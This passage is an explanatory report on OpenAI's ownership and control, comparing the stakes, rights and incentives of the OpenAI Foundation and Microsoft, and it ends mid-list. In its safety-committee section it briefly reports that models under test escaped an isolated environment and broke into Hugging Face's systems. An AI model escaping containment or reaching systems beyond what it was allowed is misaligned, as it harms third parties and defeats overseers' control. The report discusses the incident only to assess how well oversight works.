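# The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft as near-equal shareholders of OpenAI: stakes, rights and incentives

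## Who owns and who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, consists of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation"), and a business, OpenAI Group PBC ("the Group"). The Group builds and sells the AI models and raises money from investors. The Foundation controls the Group and owns part of it. Microsoft owns a stake of about the same size. It also rents computing power to the Group, licenses the Group's models and sells AI products that compete with them. That makes Microsoft a strategic investor, meaning a shareholder that also does business with the company.

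Nobody owns the Foundation, because its founders registered it in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, a legal form without shareholders, according to OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015). Its charitable purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", according to founding documents quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy groups against the company's restructuring. OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The state holds a charity's directors to account, as shareholders would in a company that had them. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG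 Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Shares, votes and the public benefit corporation

A share in a company usually gives its holder part of the company's value and a vote on who sits on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Someone with a tenth of the ordinary shares then has a tenth of both the value and the votes. A company can also issue classes of shares with different rights, and founders of technology companies often use these to keep control after selling most of the value to others. A holder's economic stake is the portion of the company's value it owns, regardless of its votes. Its control rights are its powers to appoint and remove directors and to approve or block decisions.

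Ownership and control are almost completely separate at OpenAI. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between OpenAI and the state official who supervises charities there, the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. It keeps that power as long as it holds those shares, regardless of the size of its economic stake. On those terms, the Foundation could still appoint every director if it owned 5 percent of the Group's value and Microsoft owned half.

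PBC stands for public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation ultimately work for the financial benefit of its stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* instead requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The Group's stated benefit is the same as the Foundation's mission.

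The duty is loose. A director meets it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". People who stand to gain from the public benefit have no claim against the directors if it never arrives. Only stockholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less). The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than 2 percent.

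A court first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A privately held public benefit corporation raised needed capital from two existing investors, on terms that would increase their ownership from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, arguing among other things that the committee in charge had not properly tested the market for a better offer. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh all three interests even in a sale of control, rather than seek only the best price for stockholders, as directors of an ordinary corporation must.

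That ruling protects directors who accept less money for the sake of a mission. By the same reasoning, it gives a good deal of room to directors who favor money over the mission, so long as they are informed and have no conflict of interest. The corporate form alone therefore allows caution but does not guarantee it, and much depends on who chooses the directors. Under one stricter rule, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained this condition before it agreed not to oppose the 2025 restructuring.

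### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its backers, including Elon Musk and current chief executive Sam Altman, pledged $1 billion. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reported that only a fraction of the money arrived, according to tax records. Training large neural networks soon cost tens of millions of dollars, and Altman and others concluded that a laboratory funded by donations could not keep up with Google.

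In March 2019, OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit. Anything above that limit belonged to the nonprofit, which also kept control of the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter took priority, even if they lost their whole financial stake. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial interest in the subsidiary, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

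Microsoft became the dominant investor that July. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, reports investments of $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, puts the total at more than $13 billion. Game Industry Library (2026), summarizing one of Microsoft's quarterly filings, reports that Microsoft had committed $13 billion and funded $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025.

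### Who stood where in the queue for profits

The cap for the first round of investors in 2019 was 100 times their money. TechCrunch put it in simple terms: an investor who paid in $10 million would reach the limit only after receiving $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately and expected later ones to accept lower multiples. Microsoft's did turn out lower. The documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 set out the following order of payment:

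1. OpenAI's first investors recover the capital they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft's share falls to 49 percent, until it has made a profit of $92 billion. The other investors and the employees take another 49 percent, until they have received about $150 billion.
4. Once the holders reach their caps, their shares pass to the nonprofit.

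In the third stage, two shares of 49 percent leave 2 percent. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) gives a matching figure of roughly 2 percent for the nonprofit's stake, based on press reports from 2023.

OpenAI would have had to earn about $205 billion in profit, on top of whatever repaid the first investors, before Microsoft reached its limit. Paying Microsoft $13 billion out of three-quarters of profits would take about $17 billion of profit, and paying it a further $92 billion out of 49 percent would take about $188 billion more. In 2022, OpenAI expected to lose $544.5 million on revenue of just under $30 million. Kahn (2023), in *Who’s getting the better deal in Microsoft’s $10 billion tie-up*, estimated that paying Microsoft off would take a decade even if profits began in 2024 and doubled every year. In a July 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's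 finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and was therefore not "terribly constraining".

The nonprofit was therefore last in line for OpenAI's profits. It would have received almost nothing if the company had been moderately successful, but most of the profits if it had been enormously successful. Microsoft, by contrast, had a large claim on the first couple of hundred billion dollars of profit and none after that.

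Control of OpenAI was separate from claims on its profits. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard of it minutes before Altman did. The board could do this even though the nonprofit had a claim to only about 2 percent of near-term profits, while Microsoft, which had the largest claim, had no vote on the decision. Altman returned within days under a reconstituted board, which suggests that formal control was not the only source of power.

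### What the recapitalization changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to abolish the caps. Under that plan the nonprofit would also have lost control of the business and become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Funding from the Japanese group SoftBank and other investors depended on OpenAI's conversion to a company with ordinary shares. Microsoft also had to consent, because its 2019 contract gave it the right to approve changes to the structure. Nolan describes the negotiations with Microsoft, which lasted nearly a year, as the main obstacle.

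The recapitalization, which exchanged the old capped interests for ordinary shares in the Group, closed on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake as 26 percent of the Group, worth about $130 billion, and that of current and former employees and other investors as 47 percent. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, valued at about $135 billion in a joint statement by the two companies (OpenAI, 2025). Both figures imply that the whole Group was worth around $500 billion. New share issues have since lowered the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

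Shareholders are no longer paid in a set order, and their gains are no longer capped. All holders now own the same type of stock, which OpenAI describes as sharing proportionally in any growth. At the October 2025 percentages, a $100 billion rise in the Group's value would add $26 billion to the value of the Foundation's stake and $27 billion to Microsoft's, and a $100 billion fall would reduce them by the same amounts. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the Foundation's chair, Taylor (2025), presented this as a merit of the new design, because the charity has more to spend when the company does better. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to "AI resilience", meaning practical defenses against the risks of AI.

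It is hard to tell whether the charity made a good trade. It gave up its claim on all profits above the investors' caps and received a claim on about a quarter of all profits, starting now. On the 2023 terms, the caps totaled about $255 billion ($105 billion for Microsoft, counting its capital, and $150 billion for the others). If we leave aside the first investors' capital, a claim on all profits above $255 billion is worth more than a claim on 26 percent of all profits once lifetime profits pass roughly $345 billion. Buyers who valued the Group at $500 billion were presumably hoping for more than that, which lends some weight to the complaint that the public lost out. But this calculation leaves out investors who joined after 2023 with limits of their own, and it treats a dollar in the distant future as equal to a dollar today, both of which make the old arrangement look better than it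 was. Not For Private Gain accepts that 26 percent is well above the 9 to 19 percent that press reports had implied in January 2025, but withholds a final verdict because OpenAI has not disclosed the latest caps or the full terms of the warrant.

The effect on incentives is clearer. Before October 2025, the nonprofit controlled a business whose ordinary profits went almost entirely to others. The Foundation now has about as much money at stake in the business it controls as the largest commercial investor, Microsoft. Microsoft answers to its own shareholders and has no vote on who joins the Group's board. The Foundation appoints that board, and its charitable mission may sometimes require giving up revenue, for instance by holding back a model. It is unclear whether the Foundation will use its power differently from an investor, since its wealth, like Microsoft's stake, rises and falls with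 the Group's share price.

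## How large are the two stakes, and are they still nearly equal?

The two stakes are still within about one percentage point of each other, but both are smaller than they were in October 2025. Microsoft owned about 25 percent of the Group on 30 June 2026, according to its annual report, down from about 27 percent at the recapitalization. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's 26 percent stake in the same proportion, the Foundation owned about 24 percent on that date.

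Both stakes have gained value since October 2025 because investors have paid more for each share. At the price of OpenAI's 2026 funding round, the Foundation's shares are worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion, and Microsoft's are worth about $197 billion, up from $135 billion.

### How new shares shrink both stakes

When a company sells new shares, everyone who does not buy any ends up with a smaller percentage of a larger company. This is called dilution. In its 2026 round OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, a figure that includes the new money. The new investors' portion is therefore 122 divided by 852, or 14.3 percent, and existing holders keep 85.7 percent of the percentage they had before:

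- The Foundation goes from 26 percent to 22.3 percent (26 × 0.857).
- Microsoft goes from 27 percent to 23.1 percent (27 × 0.857).

The gap between the two stakes narrows from 1 percentage point to just under 0.9. The Foundation owns about 96 percent as much as Microsoft both before and after the round, because the round shrinks both stakes by the same proportion. Two more rounds of the same proportions would reduce the Foundation's stake to 16.4 percent and Microsoft's to 17.0 percent. Issuing shares to the Group's employees dilutes both stakes in the same way.

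This kind of dilution leaves the value of existing holders' stakes unchanged on the day of the sale but reduces their share of later growth. Investors valued the Group at $730 billion before the new money arrived and $852 billion afterward. The Foundation's stake fell from 26 percent to 22.3 percent but was worth about $190 billion both times. If the Group's value rises by a further $100 billion, the Foundation gains $22.3 billion instead of the $26 billion it would have gained with its earlier stake. Its power to appoint the Group's directors stays the same.

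The two stakes stay close only if neither holder buys or sells much on its own. Microsoft does not seem to have bought enough to keep its percentage from falling. It had paid in $11.8 billion by the end of March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI*, and $11.9 billion by the end of June, while its total commitment stayed at $13 billion.

The dollar values are less certain than the percentages. The $852 billion valuation is the price per share that investors paid for about a seventh of the company, multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has tried to sell a quarter of OpenAI at once, and a seller of that size might have to accept a much lower price per share.

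### Why published percentages disagree

Published figures for Microsoft's stake range from 23.3 to 27 percent. Microsoft's October 2025 statement, reproduced by the investment news aggregator invest24, gave roughly 27 percent on an "as-converted diluted basis". This basis treats all investments that can be exchanged for ordinary shares as if they already had been, and includes shares OpenAI has promised but not yet issued, such as those for employees. A leaked ownership table puts the stake at 26.79 percent.

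Microsoft again reported its stake as about 27 percent as of the end of December 2025 and March 2026, and about 25 percent as of the end of June. Wikipedia lists 23.3 percent for Microsoft and 22.5 percent for the Foundation.

The figures probably differ mostly because they are from different dates. Wikipedia's figures are within a few tenths of a point of what the whole $122 billion round would produce, so they seem to include all of its shares, while Microsoft's figure for June seems to include only some of them. A fall from 27 to 25 percent implies that new shares made up about 7.4 percent of the enlarged company, or about $58 billion of new money at the round's price. Because Microsoft rounds its percentages, the true amount could be anywhere from about $30 billion to $90 billion, still well short of $122 billion. We would expect this if investors were paying in instalments and receiving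 their shares as they paid.

A delay in Microsoft's bookkeeping could have the same effect, because its accounting policy allows it to record investments of this type up to three months late when it lacks sufficient financial information. A difference in counting method is a weaker explanation. Microsoft's filings describe the stake as "as-converted" without the word "diluted", and leaving out promised shares would raise the percentage. But Microsoft used the same wording for the 27 percent in March and the 25 percent in June, so something else must have caused the fall.

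The table below puts the figures in order of date. The Foundation's percentages after October 2025 are calculations that assume equal dilution.

| Date | Foundation | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 26%, worth $130 billion | about 27%, worth $135 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | shares worth $140.2 billion, plus rights worth $26.8 billion | about 27% |
| 31 March 2026 | no separate figure | about 27% |
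| 30 June 2026 | about 24% (calculated) | about 25% |
| After all shares in the $122 billion round are issued | about 22.3%, worth $190 billion (calculated) | about 23.1%, worth $197 billion (calculated) |

### The stake in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft also reports gains and losses on OpenAI every quarter, which reflect changes in its share of OpenAI's book value rather than in what the stake would sell for. Microsoft uses the equity method, which accountants apply when an investor has significant influence over a company but does not control it. Each quarter it calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, and records the change as income or loss. Book value leaves out most of what investors are paying for, which is the profits they expect OpenAI to earn.

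Under this method, a holder can record a gain simply because others buy new shares. Suppose a company has net assets of $50 billion on its books and investors value it at $450 billion. A holder with 27 percent has $13.5 billion of the book value. The company then sells new shares for $50 billion, a tenth of the enlarged company. The holder now has 24.3 percent of $100 billion, or $24.3 billion, and records a "dilution gain" of $10.8 billion. The stake's market value is $121.5 billion both before the sale (27 percent of $450 billion) and after it (24.3 percent of $500 billion).

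The recapitalization produced a dilution gain. In the quarter in which it closed, Microsoft's net profit was $38.5 billion including the effect of OpenAI and $30.9 billion without it, according to figures in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). For the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded net gains of $6.5 billion before tax, compared with losses of $4.8 billion the year before. In the quarter to September 2026, OpenAI added only $207 million to net income, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. Between October 2025 and the 2026 round, the market value of Microsoft's stake rose by about $62 billion, nearly ten times the gain in its accounts for the year. These amounts do not fit om.co's interpretation of the dilution gain as a markup to OpenAI's latest funding price.

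Microsoft says in its accounts that it uses this calculation because its "liquidation rights and priorities differ from our underlying ownership interest". If the Group closed and distributed its assets, Microsoft's payment would therefore not depend only on its percentage stake. om.co describes the instrument as convertible preferred stock, which usually entitles its holder to some money back before ordinary shareholders are paid. If that is right, and the Foundation's shares have no such priority, the two stakes are close to equal when OpenAI does well, but Microsoft's is safer if OpenAI collapses.

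### The Foundation's tax filing and its warrant

The Foundation valued its interests in the Group at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to its tax filing for that year, which The New York Times obtained and reported on 1 December 2026. Of this, $140.2 billion was shares and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The total makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation (Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

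If the $140.2 billion represents 26 percent of the Group, the whole company was worth about $539 billion at the time. Microsoft's 27 percent would then have been worth about $146 billion, about $5 billion more than the Foundation's shares. With the rights included, the Foundation's stake was worth about $21 billion more than Microsoft's, or roughly 15 percent.

凤凰网 identifies the rights as warrants, which matches the warrant that OpenAI announced at the recapitalization. To meet the warrant's tenfold condition by the end of its 15 years, in about October 2040, the share price would have to grow by an average of about 16.6 percent a year. With no new shares, a tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would make the company worth $5 trillion. Because the 2026 round added shares, the same share price would now make it worth about $5.8 trillion. The share price in that round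 was about 46 percent above that of October 2025, so it would have to rise almost sevenfold from there.

OpenAI has not published the number of shares that the warrant covers, but a rough minimum can be estimated from the tax filing. A conditional right to a share cannot be worth more than the share. The Foundation's valuers put the rights at $26.8 billion, or 19 percent of the value of the shares that the Foundation already owned. If that valuation is sound, the warrant must cover at least 19 percent as many shares as the Foundation had, or about 5 percent of the Group. The real number is probably higher, because the condition is hard to meet. For example, if the valuers treated each conditional share as worth half of an ordinary one, the warrant would cover about 10 percent of the Group.

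After the 2026 round, the Foundation trails Microsoft by less than one percentage point, so a warrant for about 1 percent of the Group would make its stake the larger of the two. A warrant of the minimum size would end the near-equality, raising the Foundation's stake from 22.3 percent to about 25.5 percent and reducing Microsoft's from 23.1 percent to about 22 percent, if nothing else changed. At ten times the October 2025 price, the extra shares would be worth about $250 billion.

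At nine times the October 2025 price, the Foundation's warrant would still yield no shares, and the Foundation and Microsoft would have gained almost the same amount of money. Past ten times, the Foundation's gain would jump well above Microsoft's. The two stakes are therefore nearly equal in most outcomes investors might expect, but unequal if OpenAI becomes about as valuable as the largest companies in the world. This gives the Foundation a reason that Microsoft lacks to care about very large, distant gains.

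### How much of each owner's wealth is in OpenAI

Similar stakes can matter very differently to their owners. The Foundation's shares and rights in the Group made up essentially all of the $167 billion in its tax filing. It must also have some cash, since it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. 凤凰网 reported that it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months before December 2026. Even if it had $2 billion in the bank at the end of 2025, OpenAI would still have accounted for almost 99 percent of its wealth.

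Microsoft's $197 billion stake in the Group is about 6.7 percent of Microsoft's own market value, or about $27 of each $396 share. Microsoft had 7.43 billion shares outstanding in April 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). At the average of $396.19 it paid for the shares it bought back in June, the company is worth about $2.9 trillion. Its total exposure to OpenAI is larger than the stake because the two companies also do other business together.

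If OpenAI's share price fell by half, each holder would lose a little under $100 billion. Microsoft's loss would be about 3 percent of its market value, and it would still have its software and cloud businesses. The Foundation would lose about half of everything it owns, possibly more because a lower share price would also make the warrant less likely to pay out.

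## What can each shareholder make OpenAI do or stop it from doing?

The Foundation can replace the Group's directors, veto certain changes to the company and stop the release of a model on safety grounds. Microsoft owns slightly more of the Group but has no known power to do any of these things alone. As a shareholder, it can take part in removing directors and can sue them.

The Foundation still has less power than the word "control" suggests. Most of its powers let it refuse something or change the people in charge. Outside safety and security, it has no direct say over prices, fundraising, computing contracts or product plans.

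### Choosing and removing directors

Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares that let the Foundation appoint the Group's directors, according to the California Attorney General's memorandum.

The same memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain cites a provision in the Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, that also lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI's page on its structure mentions only the Foundation's power to replace directors "at any time".

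Microsoft's stake matters more in a vote to remove a director than anywhere else. Removal requires two-thirds of the votes. If each share carries one vote, the shareholders other than the Foundation had 74 percent of the votes in October 2025, but only 47 percent without Microsoft's 27. They therefore cannot remove a director against the Foundation's wishes unless Microsoft agrees, and Microsoft would need the support of about 84 percent of the votes held by everyone else. That requirement would fall to about 80 percent once OpenAI has issued all the shares in its $122 billion round. After two more rounds of the same proportions, the shareholders other than the Foundation and Microsoft would own almost exactly two-thirds of the shares, nearly enough to remove a director without either of them. These figures are rough because the published stakes count promised shares that cannot vote yet,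 and some classes of shares may carry more votes than others.

Even a successful vote would achieve little by itself, because the Foundation chooses the replacements. The Group's board had nine members in September 2026, so shareholders could remove three in a year, and the Foundation could replace them with three people who hold the same views. Not For Private Gain still calls the provision a weakness, since investors could use it against directors who seem too attached to the mission. This seems unlikely while it requires Microsoft and four-fifths of the other investors and employees to act together.

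It has also become harder for the Foundation to dismiss the chief executive. Bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the Group's directors who are not employees, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was once enough, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports his account. With eight such directors, a dismissal needs six votes, so three directors can block it. The Foundation's board could first replace the directors who oppose a dismissal, but that would be slower and more visible than in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman directly.

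### Decisions that need the Foundation's consent

The California memorandum lists six actions that the Group cannot take without the Foundation's written approval:

- changing its corporate governance guidelines;
- changing the article of its certificate that sets out its public benefit;
- selling material assets or agreeing to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and other changes of control;
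- issuing more Class N shares;
- creating other shares that vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for an existing class called Class B common stock;
- changing its certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately.

Without the Foundation's agreement, Microsoft could not buy OpenAI and investors could not vote themselves the right to choose directors. These approval rights protect the Foundation's position well but are of little use for steering the company. Ordinary fundraising does not need the Foundation's approval, so the Group can dilute its economic stake without it. A stock market listing does not need approval either, although preparing for one might involve changes that do. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers will survive.

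The Foundation can also require the Group to supply, free of charge, the staff, research, AI models and other services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the Foundation could use this right to assemble a team of engineers to check the Group's safety work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence by September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to oversight, although it had hired people to run its grant programs.

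The nonprofit could once have decided not to sell AGI at all, because OpenAI had reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit and Microsoft's license excluded AGI. The Foundation has lost that power and now has the same powers over AGI as over any other model.

### The rule for safety and security decisions

On most questions, the Group's board decides how much weight to give the mission, money and other interests, as Claims Journal (2026) explains. The Group's certificate makes an exception for safety and security, where the board and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may consider only the mission. The old capped-profit company's operating agreement put the mission above everything else in all decisions, according to a May 2025 letter by Not For Private Gain, so the new rule preserves part of that protection.

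The rule bars a director from voting to release a risky model on the grounds that a delay would cost shareholders money. The Foundation is itself a shareholder, so a fall in the value of its own stake should not count as a reason for release either.

But the rule does not require anyone to be cautious. A director who believes that wide access to AI benefits humanity can vote for an early release in good conscience. Another might argue that revenue pays for research the mission needs, or that a richer Foundation can give more to charity. A court would find it hard to tell whether such arguments were sincere or hid a commercial motive. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University scholar quoted in Fortune (2026), points out that neither organization's stated mission mentions safety, which makes it hard to hold the boards accountable for it. The certificate partly answers this criticism by barring directors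 from considering money in decisions about safety and security. But directors must still decide those matters by asking whether AGI "benefits all of humanity", a test that leaves the outcome almost entirely to their judgment.

OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". Launching a product a month early could be a commercial decision, a safety decision or both, and whoever classifies it also determines whether the directors may consider money. Not For Private Gain says it is unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

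### Holding back a model, step by step

The Safety and Security Committee consists of members of the Foundation's board. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. A decision to hold back a model would go roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model under the Preparedness Framework, the company's written procedure for deciding when a model is safe to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are sufficient.
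2. The committee reviews the model before release and can ask for more information. Kolter may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and receives everything the Group's directors receive, so the committee can also raise a concern itself.
3. The committee approves the release, demands further safeguards or halts it. It may halt a release even if the model has passed every test in the company's own procedure.
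4. The Group has to comply, because the attorneys general required it to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not given details of when or why the committee stepped in.

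Nothing in the California memorandum allows the Group's managers, directors or shareholders to overrule the committee. If the Group released a model against the committee's decision, it would break its contract with the Foundation. The Foundation's full board, however, set out the committee's powers in a resolution of September 2024, and could presumably rewrite that resolution or change the committee's members. It would have to tell the California attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the full board could directly reverse one of the committee's decisions.

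It is also unclear how much power the committee has over work inside the company. It oversees both the development and deployment of models, but its explicit power is to halt releases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Halting public release would not have prevented this, but ordering the company to change how it tests its models might have, if the committee had known enough to do so. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs.

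The committee also depends heavily on the Group for information. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. They can stop a model that worries them, but they may not learn of a problem that the Group's staff have missed or played down.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

A spokesperson for Delaware's attorney general said that state officials rarely intervene in a company's charter, and that when they do, it usually concerns nonprofit hospitals (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The officials had unusual leverage over OpenAI because the company wanted assurance that they would not oppose its recapitalization. In return, they obtained about 20 commitments, including the mission-only rule and the committee's powers.

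The other commitments include a majority of independent directors on the Group's board, a public report on the mission at least once a year, and continued work to reduce risks to teenagers. The Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, and use it to carry out the mission. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise would legally bind the Group only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

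California's attorney general can enforce the agreement in the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. Both states can also act under charity law if the Foundation's directors breach their duties to the mission. In principle, that would cover a committee that allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or a board that kept Group directors who were undermining the mission.

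Neither official can order OpenAI to withhold a model without going to court, and the agreement does not require OpenAI to notify them of each release. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the Group, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense. If the attorney general still objects when the period ends, blocking the change requires a court order. Routine supervision takes place through meetings, held twice a year with members of a Foundation board committee and at least quarterly with senior people from the Group.

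Proving a breach would be difficult. If a model the committee had approved later caused serious harm, the harm would not show that the directors had acted disloyally or carelessly. The best evidence would be a written record of their reasons at the time. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require such records for important decisions.

In September 2026 the same campaign reviewed each commitment. It found OpenAI compliant on the most straightforward ones, such as the location of its headquarters and the Foundation's ownership of the Class N shares. It judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation and the independence of directors. The campaign opposes the restructuring, and on many points it could only presume compliance because OpenAI has disclosed so little. California's attorney general has since begun to investigate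 the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. Such an investigation can lead to penalties or changes, but only after the original mistake has happened.

### Microsoft's rights as a shareholder

Microsoft has no right to name a director, since the Foundation appoints them all. Neither OpenAI's account of its structure nor the California memorandum mentions an observer seat or a veto for Microsoft. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board after Altman's return in November 2023, but gave up the seat in July 2024.

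Microsoft had the right to block a change in OpenAI's structure and used it to negotiate its stake and new partnership terms, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft kept any similar right by contract. Large investors often sign agreements that give them regular financial reports, a say over certain transactions or the right to join in later share sales, and companies seldom publish these agreements before going public.

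Microsoft's power to block some changes may depend on the type of shares it owns. Although OpenAI describes all holders' stock as the same type, the Group's certificate authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, an article from a Delaware company-registration firm. Preferred shares often come with a vote on changes that would harm their holders, such as a new series that ranks ahead of them. Delaware law also gives any class of shareholders a vote on charter amendments that would worsen its rights. If Microsoft's shares are preferred, as its accounts suggest, it probably has some vote of this kind. That vote would protect its money but would not help it get a model released sooner.

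Microsoft clearly receives financial information from OpenAI, since it needs this to prepare its own quarterly accounts. Delaware law also allows any stockholder with a proper purpose to inspect certain books and records. Accountants generally presume that an investor with at least 20 percent of the votes has significant influence, so Microsoft's use of the equity method doesn't show whether it has special rights.

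Most of Microsoft's leverage probably comes from its contracts, which can give it influence without a vote on the board. These include the license to OpenAI's models and the Group's October 2025 commitment to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025).

### Who can sue the directors?

The Foundation and Microsoft each own well over the 2 percent needed to sue over the directors' balancing duty. At the price of the 2026 round, 2 percent of the Group is worth about $17 billion, so very few other investors could sue alone. A stock market listing would lower the threshold to $2 million worth of shares, which would let many more investors challenge the directors. Most of them would presumably care more about returns than about the mission.

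Microsoft could argue that the directors had neglected stockholders' financial interests. Its case would be weak if they had held back a model for safety reasons, because directors are not allowed to consider those interests on safety questions. Its case would be slightly stronger if they had given up revenue for some other purpose, such as offering a product free in poor countries, but the loose legal standard would still favor the directors.

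The Foundation could bring the opposite case, that the directors had neglected the mission, but it has little need to because it can replace them. Its own board would also have to authorize the lawsuit, and nine of that board's eleven members would be among the defendants. Since the public cannot sue, legal pressure on behalf of the mission has to come from the attorneys general, through their authority over the Foundation.

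### The same people on both boards

At the recapitalization, all of the Foundation's nine directors except Kolter were also directors of the Group. OpenAI said that sharing directors would help the mission and commercial success advance together and avoid "fragmented governance". Two boards with different members might well disagree about facts or delay urgent decisions, but the shared directors now have to supervise themselves.

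The Delaware Department of Justice secured terms requiring the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the Group's board. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government on testing AI models. Like Kolter, Christiano may attend the Group's board meetings but cannot vote.

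OpenAI had said that an existing director would leave the Group's board and serve only on the Foundation's. Instead, it added a new person to the Foundation's board, so no existing director had to give up a Group seat. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had left both boards by then, and two business executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both in July 2026. The Foundation therefore has eleven directors, nine of whom also serve on the Group's board. The proportion of shared directors has fallen from 89 to 82 percent, although their number has risen by one. The change probably matters most on the committee, which gained a second specialist in AI safety who owes no duty to the Group's investors. On the full board, the nine shared directors can easily outvote the two who serve only on the Foundation's board.

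Many of the shared directors also have business interests connected with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counts six of the nine:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
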